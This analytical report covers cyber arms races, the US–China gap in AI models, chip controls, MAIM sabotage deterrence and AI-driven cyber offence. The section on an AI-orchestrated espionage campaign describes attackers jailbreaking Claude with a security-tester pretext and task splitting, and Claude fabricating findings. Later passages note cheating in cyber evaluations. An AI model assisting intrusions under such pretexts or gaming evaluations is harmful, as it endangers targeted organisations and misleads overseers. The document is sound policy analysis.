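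Craig and Valeriano looked for better evidence in two other rivalries, the United States with Iran and South Korea with North Korea. They examined whether both states in each pair were building up cyber forces unusually fast, and whether they were doing so in response to each other. Studies of ordinary arms races often require spending or troop numbers to grow by 8 per cent a year for three years in a row. Data on cyber forces are too patchy for that test, so Craig and Valeriano compared cyber budgets with the wider budgets they belonged to.

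In June 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer virus that had destroyed 984 centrifuges, about a fifth of the total, at an Iranian nuclear plant. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made it. Iran set up a council to control its cyber policy in March 2012, and in August it attacked the Saudi oil company Aramco and wiped data from about 30,000 computers. In January 2013 an American general said the attack on the plant had "generated a reaction" and announced plans to add 1,000 cyber staff to his command. Cyber Command's budget rose from $124 million in 2010 to $447 million in 2014, although total US defence spending fell every year. Iran's cyber security budget rose from $3.4 million in 2013 to $19.8 million in 2015.

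North Korea started 10 of the 11 known cyber incidents between the two Koreas from 2001 to 2011. South Korea created a cyber command in 2010 and named the North as the reason. In 2012 it planned to enlarge the command from 200 people to 1,000, and after an attack on banks and television stations in 2013 it said it would train another 5,000. Estimates based largely on defectors' accounts suggest that the number of North Korean hackers grew twelvefold between 2009 and 2015, though defectors have reasons to exaggerate.

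Craig and Valeriano think both pairs fit the description of an arms race, but admit they cannot prove that either state's build-up caused the other's. American officials probably worried more about China and Russia than about Iran, and the same budget paid for defence against all three. Iran was also reacting to an attack that had already happened, which is a stronger motive than a rival's budget. Neither case shows how the United States, China and Russia respond to each other.

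In *Understanding the Proliferation of Cyber Capabilities*, Craig used a larger data set, covering 95 countries, to examine how much threats explain the creation of military cyber units. The number of units rose from 5 in 2000 to 63 in 2017, spreading faster than battleships, aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons had. Craig tested whether a country was more likely to create a unit in a given year if it had been attacked in the previous three years.

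| Attack in the previous three years? | Country-years | Units created | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 194 | 19 | 9.8% |
| No | 1,041 | 32 | 3.1% |

Countries that had suffered an attack were about three times as likely to create a unit, a difference far too large to be chance. Still, most of the 51 new units appeared in countries that had not been attacked. If the attacked countries had created units at the same rate as the others, they would have created about 6 instead of 19, so attacks account for about 13 of the new units, or a quarter. The true share could be smaller, because hackers tend to attack rich and well-connected countries that might have built cyber forces anyway. But rivalry could explain more of the units than attacks do, since a state may react to a neighbour's new cyber unit before anyone has used it.

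Later research points to other causes. Kostyuk (2024), in *Allies and diffusion of state military cybercapacity*, argues that threats alone cannot explain the pattern and that alliances explain it more consistently, because allies with cyber forces help their partners start their own. A small NATO country may therefore create a cyber unit more because of American help than because of Russian hacking. Kirisci and Haskologlu (2025) emphasize the professionalism of a country's armed forces, since even a well-funded army needs good organization to handle cyber threats. In Richardson's model, professionalism would belong in *g*. Help from an ally does not fit neatly into either term, because the ally may be reacting to the same rival.

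### The Beijing parade and the Fury

The best-documented case of one great power reacting to another's autonomous weapons began at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. With President Putin and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un as guests, President Xi showed off several models of drone that could fly themselves into battle beside fighter jets. The Pentagon then concluded that its programme was behind China's, according to three American defence and intelligence officials cited in *US, China race to build AI weapons* (Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, New York Times, April 2026). The officials also believed that Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones.

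Officials then pressed American companies to move faster. In March 2026 Anduril, a Californian defence start-up, began making a similar drone, the Fury, at a new factory near Columbus, Ohio. Production started three months early, and one defence official described this as part of an effort to close the gap with China.

The parade can explain only part of the American programme, which began before it. In April 2024 the US Air Force chose Anduril and its competitor General Atomics to develop such drones, and Anduril announced the Ohio factory in January 2025. The Fury would have been built without the parade, which probably brought it forward by no more than three months. The Chinese drones were also in development before the parade, perhaps partly because of American plans. The officials spoke anonymously, and both the Pentagon and Anduril gain if Congress believes that China is ahead.

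Even so, the episode has every step of an arms race. Officials saw a rival's weapon, judged that they were behind and pushed for speed. The episode is good evidence that the American *k* is above zero, but one production line opening three months early cannot show that *k* is close to 1.

### Other reasons to build

The war in Ukraine would have persuaded many governments to buy drones even if China had shown nothing in Beijing. Horowitz calls the war "a laboratory for the world". Ukrainians turned cheap racing drones into weapons that eventually killed more soldiers than artillery did, and used remote-controlled boats to pin down Russia's Black Sea fleet. Fox News attributes the American request to the "math problem" of defending against Iran's cheap drones with expensive interceptors.

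The timing of the war with Iran complicates this account. Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) connects the request with weapons used in that war. But Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said officials had drawn up the budget before the fighting began, according to the website of the radio station 95.3 The Beach. The 2026 war did not cause the request, though it may have helped win support for it. Ukraine and earlier fighting in the Middle East remain possible causes.

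Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that smaller wars are also likely to speed up military AI competition, because they show what new weapons can do and help them spread. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn. The paper's judgment is about the direction of the effect, not its size, but it suggests that the war in Ukraine and great-power rivalry are hard to separate, since an American planner who watches Russian drones there learns about a useful weapon and a possible enemy at the same time.

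Companies have an interest in talk of a race. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, says politicians and companies often invoke the race with China to argue for light regulation of AI. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said in May 2025 that the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers. CEPA, a Washington research organisation, says that profit drives AI development and that the leading companies do not build weapons. It also warns that there are so many measures of who is ahead that anyone can pick those that suit their story.

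This is better evidence about regulation than about weapons. An AI company that wants fewer rules gains from the fear of China even if the Pentagon buys nothing. Private US investment in AI probably exceeds $700 billion in 2026, twelve times the Pentagon's request for AI and joint command and control. Most of that investment would continue without any military rival. Arms makers such as Anduril, however, sell more when the Pentagon is worried about China, and their lobbying could raise military spending directly.

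Some projects began because the armed forces had a practical problem. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to help analysts sort through drone images. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who helped create it, told the New York Times that the military was collecting more footage, satellite pictures and intercepted signals than anyone could make sense of. "We had a problem we could not solve without AI," he said. The United States would have had that problem even without China, although Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who ordered the project, was also worried about Chinese military AI.

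Official explanations combine these motives. In a budget document quoted by GovCIO Media, the Pentagon says its drone money will help protect troops from cheap uncrewed systems used by "near-peer competitors, rogue states and non-state actors". The Senate committee names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and also complains that the armed forces have been slow to learn from modern battlefields. Both lists are probably sincere, but they are of little use for measuring *k*, because a department that wants money has reason to mention every threat.

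### Telling the explanations apart

Even in Richardson's simple model, it is impossible to tell from total spending whether rivalry or something else caused a build-up. Suppose two states each rise from a level of 20 to 40. This could happen because their own reasons for arming doubled, with *g* going from 10 to 20 while *k* stayed at 0.5, or because they started to react more strongly to each other, with *k* going from 0.5 to 0.75 while *g* stayed at 10.

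The difference appears when something outside the rivalry changes one side's spending. If a parliament forced one state's spending back to 20, its rival's spending would fall from 40 to 30 in the first case and to 25 in the second. It would be a rough test if Congress refused to pass the $350 billion because of domestic politics and not because of news from China. If Chinese military AI projects then carried on as before, that would suggest China's *k* is small.

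What governments buy is another clue to why they buy it. Planners learning mainly from Ukraine and the Middle East should want cheap short-range drones and cheap interceptors, while those worried mainly about China should want aircraft that can fly long distances over the Pacific, like the Fury. If lobbying matters most, the money should go to products that companies already sell and to the districts of powerful legislators, regardless of the enemy. The American request contains both cheap drones and advanced ones, so comparing these explanations usefully would require the sums for each type of weapon over several years.

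Researchers could also compare countries. If states without a powerful rival adopt military AI about as fast as the United States and China do, ordinary modernisation is probably the main cause. Craig's cyber data come closest to such a comparison, but nobody has published a similar count for military AI. Dated internal documents would be better evidence, because they would show whether a programme began before or after the rival's move that supposedly caused it. Such American documents usually become public after some decades, but Chinese ones may never. For China, the most practical step would be to repeat the 2021 study of contracts every year and see whether purchases change after a new American weapon or budget appears.

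## How long does a lead last, and what would it buy?

Western states, Russia and China all act as if a lead in AI were worth having. Outsiders can estimate the length of the American lead by testing released models. By most estimates from 2026, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones.

### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used the index to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through their developers. The comparison roughly indicates China's position, because most leading Chinese companies release their best models as open weights and most American ones do not.

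Between 1 January and 28 May, the best open model was on average four months behind the leading model, by Epoch's estimate. For each day, Epoch looked for the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient, because Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of its data and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. That beat GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) but not Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5), so by score alone Kimi was at least five months behind.

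Epoch thinks its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and American companies do not always release their best models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap, partly because it used some private tests. In May it judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. On a public set of advanced science questions, the model scored 90 per cent against 96 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent against 78. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model looked level with American ones only two months old, although DeepSeek concedes a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). CAISI belongs to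 one of the competing governments, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. It was nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the simulation less weight because it has few simulations and none include defenders who fight back. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the Chinese models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

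Later results suggest that the cyber gap has not kept shrinking. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 finding that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber. The table shows these results beside those from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026).

| Evaluator | Date (2026) | Model | Skills tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
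| Epoch AI | May | Best open model each day | General | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

Measuring a lead in months can hide a large difference in what the models can do today. On a test of writing software exploits, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, scored 32 per cent, according to CAISI, while The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged about 76. The Chinese score may rise quickly, but the 44-point gap would matter more than the lag in months to a defender facing both countries' models this year.

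Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead, which makes it look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 per cent. Scores bunch together as models approach the maximum on a test, so a percentage gap can shrink while the lag in months stays the same.

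AISI and CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, so their figures do not cover Russia. Public tests also miss models that companies have not released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

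### Chips, copying and theft

American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The research group IFP, whose work ChinaTalk summarizes, estimates from past progress that this should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese companies close about half of that lead through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. That leaves a lead of about six and a half months, close to the measured gap, although IFP had little evidence for its distillation figure.

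Each addition of computing power extends a company's lead by less than the same amount did before, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If every doubling adds the same amount of time, each of the four doublings in a 16-fold advantage adds about three and a quarter months. American companies would lose that much of their lead by giving up half their computing power. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat without falling behind, even if China made no promises.

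In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected copying through distillation by Chinese companies. It attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, which it said was seeking skills in software engineering and long tasks. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design.

American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning and block suspicious users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' exchanges with Claude as training data. A company also cannot hide everything a model does. When Claude edits a file on a customer's computer, the customer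 can see the edit and train another model to do the same.

Theft could close the gap faster than distillation, because a spy who copied a model's parameters would have the model itself. Stealing ideas also helps rivals catch up. Hatz describes a study by the philosopher Toby Ord of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Ord concluded that ideas from a leading AI project would leak and rivals would stay close behind, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory. A leader that planned to do its safety work at the last moment would therefore have little time for it.

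Restricting access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is another way to protect a lead. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign access to the company's strongest models. ChinaTalk argues that if distillation gains China about six months, holding new American models back for an extra six months would deprive Chinese companies of about six months of material to learn from. The real lead might not shrink, even though the public would wait longer for better American models. This works less well if a Chinese company can get access through a reseller or steal the model.

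### Do controls slow China or teach it to do without?

On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. The threshold is equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The aim is to stop companies from renting chips they are not allowed to import.

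Unnamed sources told Reuters that the measures are working (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Z.ai had hoped to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of the year, but better safeguards against distillation had already delayed it, and the new rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its main releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, because China does not have enough spare capacity to replace it. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall nine months behind.

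According to the same sources, Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it can train models on their processors. Switching is difficult and expensive, so companies had little reason to do it while they could rent Nvidia's chips. Those that have lost access may become the steady customers that Chinese chipmakers need. The controls could therefore slow China for a year or two but leave it with a stronger chip industry in five years.

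This trade-off also explains the argument over selling China weaker chips. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Each sale adds to China's computing power now but takes an order away from a Chinese rival such as Huawei. Whether the sales make sense for Washington depends mostly on how soon it thinks a lead in AI will matter.

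China's other strengths are unlikely to make up for its shortage of chips any time soon. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply and that power is no substitute for advanced chips. She also doubts that Chinese talent is returning home. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American ones in 2025.

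### Turning months into an advantage

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). Officials seldom explain how many months would be enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could safely slow down, none had a clear answer.

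The most ambitious view is that a small lead could become a large one because AI will soon improve AI. Suppose American models become good enough to do most AI research, and progress becomes ten times as fast. A Chinese company six months behind would reach the same point six months later, but by then the American company would have made five years of progress at the old pace. Some people think a lead of that size could give its owner a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on every rival. CFR thinks American companies' use of AI to develop the next models may already be widening the gap.

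The usual reply is that AI cannot speed up every part of the work. Researchers still have to wait for training runs and experiments, and those depend on a limited supply of chips. If AI makes the rest of the work ten times as fast, the parts it cannot speed up soon take most of the time.

| Share of research time AI cannot shorten | Overall speed-up | Progress in six months, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
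| None | 10 times | 60 months |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 32 months |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 11 months |

If AI can't speed up half of the research work, even infinitely fast AI could only double the pace. Nobody knows what the share is, and it may change as companies learn to get by with fewer experiments. Estimates of five years' progress and of one year's therefore differ mostly because people disagree about how research works, and evidence from inside AI companies could narrow that disagreement.

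Armed forces face further delays. Suppose a new interceptor takes two years to design, three to put into production, and one to test and train soldiers to use. If AI cut the design work to two months, the project would still take more than four years instead of six, and a rival would have time to see the weapon coming and respond. Better AI might also speed up production, once someone had built the machines. Cyber tools are the main exception, because they are software and a government can use them almost at once. A six-month lead therefore matters much more in cyber operations than in building missiles or submarines.

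Nuclear weapons also limit what a country can gain from a lead. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even an AI that matched human experts could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. Such an attack would be extremely complex, and the attacker could never rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its command systems off the internet. If Fearon is right, a lead could make a country richer and better armed without letting it dictate terms to Moscow or Beijing.

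However, leaders may not believe this. In the same collection, the strategist Karl Mueller points out that even an unfounded fear of a rival's decisive advantage could lead to a preventive attack. Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain period before such AI arrives is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because he thinks haste makes developers careless. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which a race discourages.

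### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. A state that expected this would not try, because it would lose its investment and gain nothing.

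The threat rises in steps, starting with espionage, because a government must know about a project before it can threaten it. Next come cyber attacks, which might quietly corrupt a training run or shut down a data centre's cooling, much as Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's centrifuges. If those failed, a state could attack the data centres or their power supply with bombs or missiles. Each step is more likely than the last to stop the project, but also more likely to start a war.

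MAIM appeals to a state that is losing the race mainly because the state can make these threats without good AI, as long as it has capable spies, hackers or missiles. Russia could therefore threaten an American project even though it is far behind in AI, and China would not have to catch up to protect itself.

Critics doubt that a state could detect the danger in time. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but not the software inside it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so telling them apart would require access to a rival's most sensitive secrets. MAIM's proponents reply that a serious bid would need enormous data centres and a large staff, which are hard to hide from a determined intelligence service. Ord's account of the Manhattan Project supports their argument, since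 Soviet spies infiltrated a programme far more secret than any AI company. But spies who steal a design cannot always tell how close it is to working.

States would also find it hard to tell which AI project justified an attack, because AI improves a little with every model and there is no event as clear as a missile launch. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the development to watch is AI that does AI research without people, and they want states to agree in advance on how they would respond at each step. They point out, correctly, that nuclear deterrence has worked without perfectly clear limits. But companies are handing over research to AI gradually, so a rival that waited for full automation might act too late, and one that acted early could attack a project that was never a threat.

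The most serious objection is the danger of escalation. A missile strike on a data centre in Virginia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and using inspections to reassure rivals before they strike. Even if fewer people died, an American president would still be under great pressure to retaliate. Covert attacks add the risk of misattribution, since the victim may not know who was responsible, as Mueller notes. A government whose training run failed during a crisis might blame a rival for an ordinary fault.

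Sabotage may not achieve much either. If China is six months behind and an attack delays the American project by three, China is still three months behind and has to attack again. By then the United States would have copied its models to other sites and guarded them better. The threat of a short delay is a weak deterrent, and causing a long one would probably require the kind of attack most likely to start a war.

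Other deterrence theorists would protect AI projects instead of threatening them. Hatz cites work by Seth Baum and colleagues suggesting that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Mueller's list of ways to discourage a preventive attack includes hardening and hiding AI facilities, threatening retaliation and rewarding restraint. These measures might prevent a war, but they would also weaken MAIM, which works only if every project remains vulnerable. Rivals can trust an AI industry that they are able to destroy, so a government that protects its industry may make them more afraid of it.

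### Evidence to look for

The next Chinese flagships will be a good test of the controls. If GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 arrive late and fall nine months or more behind on private tests, the controls are probably working. If models trained on Chinese chips stay within six months, China has found a substitute. Evaluators should keep using the same tests, because switching from public to private ones can by itself add months to the measured gap.

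AI companies could report how much faster their models improve when computing power stays the same, which would help show whether AI research is about to accelerate sharply. If progress sped up only in step with the supply of chips, the case for a decisive advantage would look weak. Defence ministries could publish how long they take to put a new model into regular use, since a lead shorter than that delay is worth little in battle.

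MAIM is harder to test, because a state that was deterred from seeking dominance looks the same as one that never planned to seek it. The most useful evidence would be a public statement by the US, Chinese or Russian government of which AI projects it would attack and how. Such a statement would show that at least one government takes the idea seriously, and rival states' responses would show whether the threat had made them more careful or only more secretive.

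## Does AI make cyber attack easier and escalation likelier?

A lead of a few months in AI matters most in cyber operations, and tests in 2026 show that AI has made some kinds of attack much easier. Most of the evidence on escalation predates the models tested, and it suggests that states rarely answer hacking with military force. Attacks on nuclear command may be an exception, because they can mislead leaders about whether they can still retaliate.

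### Why states keep breaking into each other's networks

Unlike a missile, which can sit in a silo for decades and still work, a hacking tool can become useless overnight. Most hacking tools depend on a flaw in someone's software. When the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can publish a patch to repair it, and the tool stops working on every computer whose owner installs the patch. The political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay note in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) that a secret flaw can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars but is worth almost nothing once it is public. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched against it within weeks of discovering it.

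A state therefore has to keep finding flaws to maintain its stock. Suppose it knows of 100 secret flaws and defenders repair 5 per cent of the remaining ones each month. After a year it would have about 54 left. If AI helped defenders repair 20 per cent a month, it would have about 7. To keep its stock at 100, the state would have to find 20 new flaws a month instead of 5, and it would probably need AI to do so.

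Access to a rival's network also takes time. Hackers have to learn how the network is arranged, steal passwords and hide a way back in. Starting during a crisis will probably be too late, so governments have their hackers break in during peacetime and stay. A state that revealed its access would lose it, so outsiders cannot tell how much it has. Each side has to guess at the other's abilities, and a cautious government will guess high.

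*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) argues that two states that mean each other no harm, but do not trust each other, will often find it prudent to break into each other's networks. According to Lawfare's summary of the argument, a state needs early access to prepare an attack, but it also needs access for the best possible defence. A state that discovers an intruder in its networks cannot easily tell whether the intruder is preparing an attack or trying to defend itself.

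Buchanan's main example comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency. In the 2000s the NSA wanted to stop a group of Chinese hackers, so it broke into five of the computers they worked from. It found the source code of their tools and information about their future targets, including biographies of White House officials. The NSA feeds intelligence like this into a system that blocks attacks on American networks. This once allowed the NSA to foresee and stop a hacking attempt against four military leaders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

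This was a defensive operation, but in an interview with Sebenius (2017) Buchanan wondered what the Chinese would have thought if they had discovered it. He compares it to stationing troops inside a rival's territory to watch for an invasion. The troops might give excellent warning, but sending them would itself be an invasion. Governments tolerate spying much more readily than such a deployment. But Buchanan writes that a hacker who is already inside a network can quickly go from copying data to damaging it.

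### What AI can do in tests

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage tasks for beginners. By May, a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, though ten attempts are too few to show that it is twice as reliable. The newer version also completed a simulation called Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

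AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives two estimates of how quickly this length has doubled. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports other estimates from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. Lyptus tested models with the help of ten security professionals and used a 50 per cent success rate.

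| Estimate | Doubling time in months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, made in November 2025 | 8 | 2.8 times |
| AISI, made in February 2026, for the period since late 2024 | 4.7 | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 | 4.3 times |

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both outperformed both of AISI's trends. AISI does not know whether this is a single jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its test has become too easy. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, so its results are comparable over time but understate what the model could do without the limit.

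The attacker in a simulated network faces no defenders, and it also starts with access and suffers no consequences for setting off an alarm, so the tests make the models look better than they would against a real opponent. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. In July it also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may reflect shortcuts as well as hacking skill.

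A test on real products gave similar results. The security company Irregular had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attack current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent. Overall, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But in a separate assessment by OpenAI, Astra took less than 12 hours to write a working attack on the hardened core of an operating system. The attack would let a user with limited access take over the machine.

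### A campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

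The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude mapped the networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of this tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and deciding which data to take.

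In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results. If four hours of AI work needs ten minutes of a person's time, one operator could supervise about 24 intrusions at once. The hackers mostly used free, widely available tools, so what was new was how much AI did with them. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its claims.

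PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that outside security experts were sceptical. Anthropic did not explain how it had traced the group to the Chinese state. It also sells the same model to defenders, so it benefits if customers think they need AI to protect themselves. However, companies are usually reluctant to announce that spies used their products. Anthropic's account is good evidence that a capable group could use AI to carry out most of an intrusion in 2025, but weaker evidence that the group worked for the Chinese state.

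### When AI helps the defender

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. A software company can let a model read its source code, which attackers often cannot see, and it does not have to hide its work. If the company repairs a flaw before selling the program, attackers cannot exploit that flaw.

In July 2026 AISI reported that it had used several leading models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, and that every model found something worth fixing. A basic commercial alarm system did not flag any of the AI agents' activity, so it might also have missed an intruder using similar agents. The British government is also trying out frontier models for its own cyber defence. Its paper *When AI leaves the lab* cautions that a high test score does not necessarily carry over to real networks.

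Finding a flaw in a program protects a computer only once its owner installs the patch. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then try to write an attack before owners install the patch. In the invented example below, AI cuts the time needed to write an attack from 60 days to one.

| System | Days until the owner installs the patch | Days exposed without AI | Days exposed with AI |
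|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Office network | 30 | 0 | 29 |
| Power station | 365 | 305 | 364 |

The cloud service stays safe because its owner updates it as fast as the attacker moves. The power station was already exposed for most of the year, and AI adds about two months to that exposure. The office network changes most, because its owner used to update it fast enough and no longer does. AI should therefore favour defenders who can update their systems within hours, and attackers wherever updates are slow.

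Many military and industrial systems are slow to update because their owners cannot switch them off, or because the original maker no longer supports them. A country with the world's best AI for finding flaws could still be vulnerable through its water pumps. Defenders' position may improve in the long run as they replace old equipment, but the years before that could be dangerous.

### Hacking has rarely led to fighting

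Easier attacks lead to a wider war only if someone responds to them with force. The best-known public record of state hacking is a dataset by Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, which counts cyber incidents between pairs of rival states. From 2001 to 2011, only 20 of 126 such pairs used cyber operations against each other. Later versions run to 2020 and list more than 400 incidents. The victims in these incidents almost never retaliated with military force. They usually hacked back, imposed sanctions, charged individual hackers or did nothing.

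In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas was using for hacking, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, notes that American cyber operations against North Korean missile tests failed to stop the missile programme but demonstrated American capability without causing escalation. Iran appears to have answered Stuxnet with hacking of its own.

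Governments probably avoid the operations most likely to start a war, so the absence of such operations from these cases does not prove that they would be safe. According to Good Authority, Gartzke argues that the United States and Israel could attack Iran's nuclear programme partly because their conventional strength discouraged Iran from striking back. These cases are therefore better evidence about strong states attacking weaker ones than about the United States and China attacking each other.

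Two Chinese campaigns are closer to that case. In February 2024 American agencies reported that a group called Volt Typhoon had hidden in the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, sometimes for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. Another group, Salt Typhoon, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies and took call records, which looks like ordinary spying on a very large scale. China denies responsibility for both. The United States responded with public warnings, sanctions and a court-approved operation to remove malware from hundreds of infected routers.

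The United States did not use military force, even against what it took to be preparation for attack. But Volt Typhoon still fits Buchanan's argument that it is hard to tell spying from preparation for attack. American officials inferred the group's purpose largely from its choice of targets, because a water company has few secrets that a foreign spy would want. If the same group had spent five years inside a defence ministry, they would have found its purpose much harder to judge.

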